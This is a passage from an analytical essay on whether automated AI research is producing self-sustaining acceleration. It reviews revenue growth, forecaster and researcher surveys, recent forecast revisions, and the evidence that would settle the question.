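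The growth of a total can also speed up when none of its parts is accelerating. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of the leading AI companies' combined revenue, which (leaving out Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even though neither company had changed its pace.

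A new method can have a similar effect. *METR Time Horizons* argues that a burst of spending on reinforcement learning explains the faster growth of time horizons. If so, the record will look the same as the start of self-sustaining acceleration for as long as the burst lasts.

### What forecasters and researchers expect

Because there is so little direct evidence, several groups have asked people for their judgement. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on general forecasting questions. They asked how likely it was that effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert answered 20% and the median superforecaster 8%.

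If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters said they would raise their estimate to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%. Superhuman scores on day-long research tasks would hardly change either group's estimate, since many already expected them by 2027. The question tests self-sustaining acceleration only indirectly, because a large enough investment in chips could also triple the pace.

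*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included doubts about explosive growth for technical reasons, such as limited computing power. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

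Company researchers explained the disagreement by saying they had watched sceptical arguments fail up close, while academics said companies have investors to impress. These explanations are plausible, but they aren't evidence about the self-improvement loop. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk may have been unusually interested in the subject.

Larger panels have tended to underestimate short-term progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though that was only five of 15 problems.

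The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the same panel answered new questions in April and May 2026. Experts expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

The panel was much more cautious about the long term. It considered AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed, and expected this agreement in 2050 if it happened. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047. People who underestimate progress over a few months may also be too cautious about decades, but the long-range question includes many jobs that a narrow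 acceleration in AI research might not affect for years.

Some forecasters have changed their views sharply since METR published its findings on Anthropic in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues, at the AI Futures Project, now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming companies do not deliberately slow down, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports similar revisions by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain.

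These revisions largely follow from METR's result, so they don't independently confirm it. Automating research also would not necessarily sustain acceleration, because a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 and still face problems that get harder faster than it improves.

### What should change people's minds

Several successive doublings of efficiency with fixed chips and staff, each faster than the last, should persuade a sceptic. If the first doubling takes a year, the third takes about nine months at an r of 1.25 and about 17 months at an r of 0.8, a difference large enough to measure. Such acceleration would directly contradict the claim that nothing in the loop makes up for falling gains. The case would be stronger if the result held in more than one laboratory and newer models kept adding more than the threshold amount to research in randomised trials. Another record benchmark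 score, a larger share of code written by AI, or even a second doubling of the pace at a company that is also buying more chips should not be enough to persuade a sceptic.

The objection that the acceleration will end, as it does in Burtsev's model, has little practical use without an estimate of how far AI would get first. Ten doublings of efficiency before growth slows would still be a thousandfold gain.

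Believers should become less confident if the gain per ECI point stays around 9% or falls while AI takes over more of the research, if efficiency stops improving whenever the scale of training stays fixed, or if progress slows in proportion when companies add chips more slowly. A believer can answer each result by saying that the threshold lies further ahead. To make the claim testable, believers would have to say in advance which model or ECI score should be enough. The most natural candidate is a superhuman AI researcher. If companies build one and each further doubling of efficiency on the same chips takes longer than the last, the software loop is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself.
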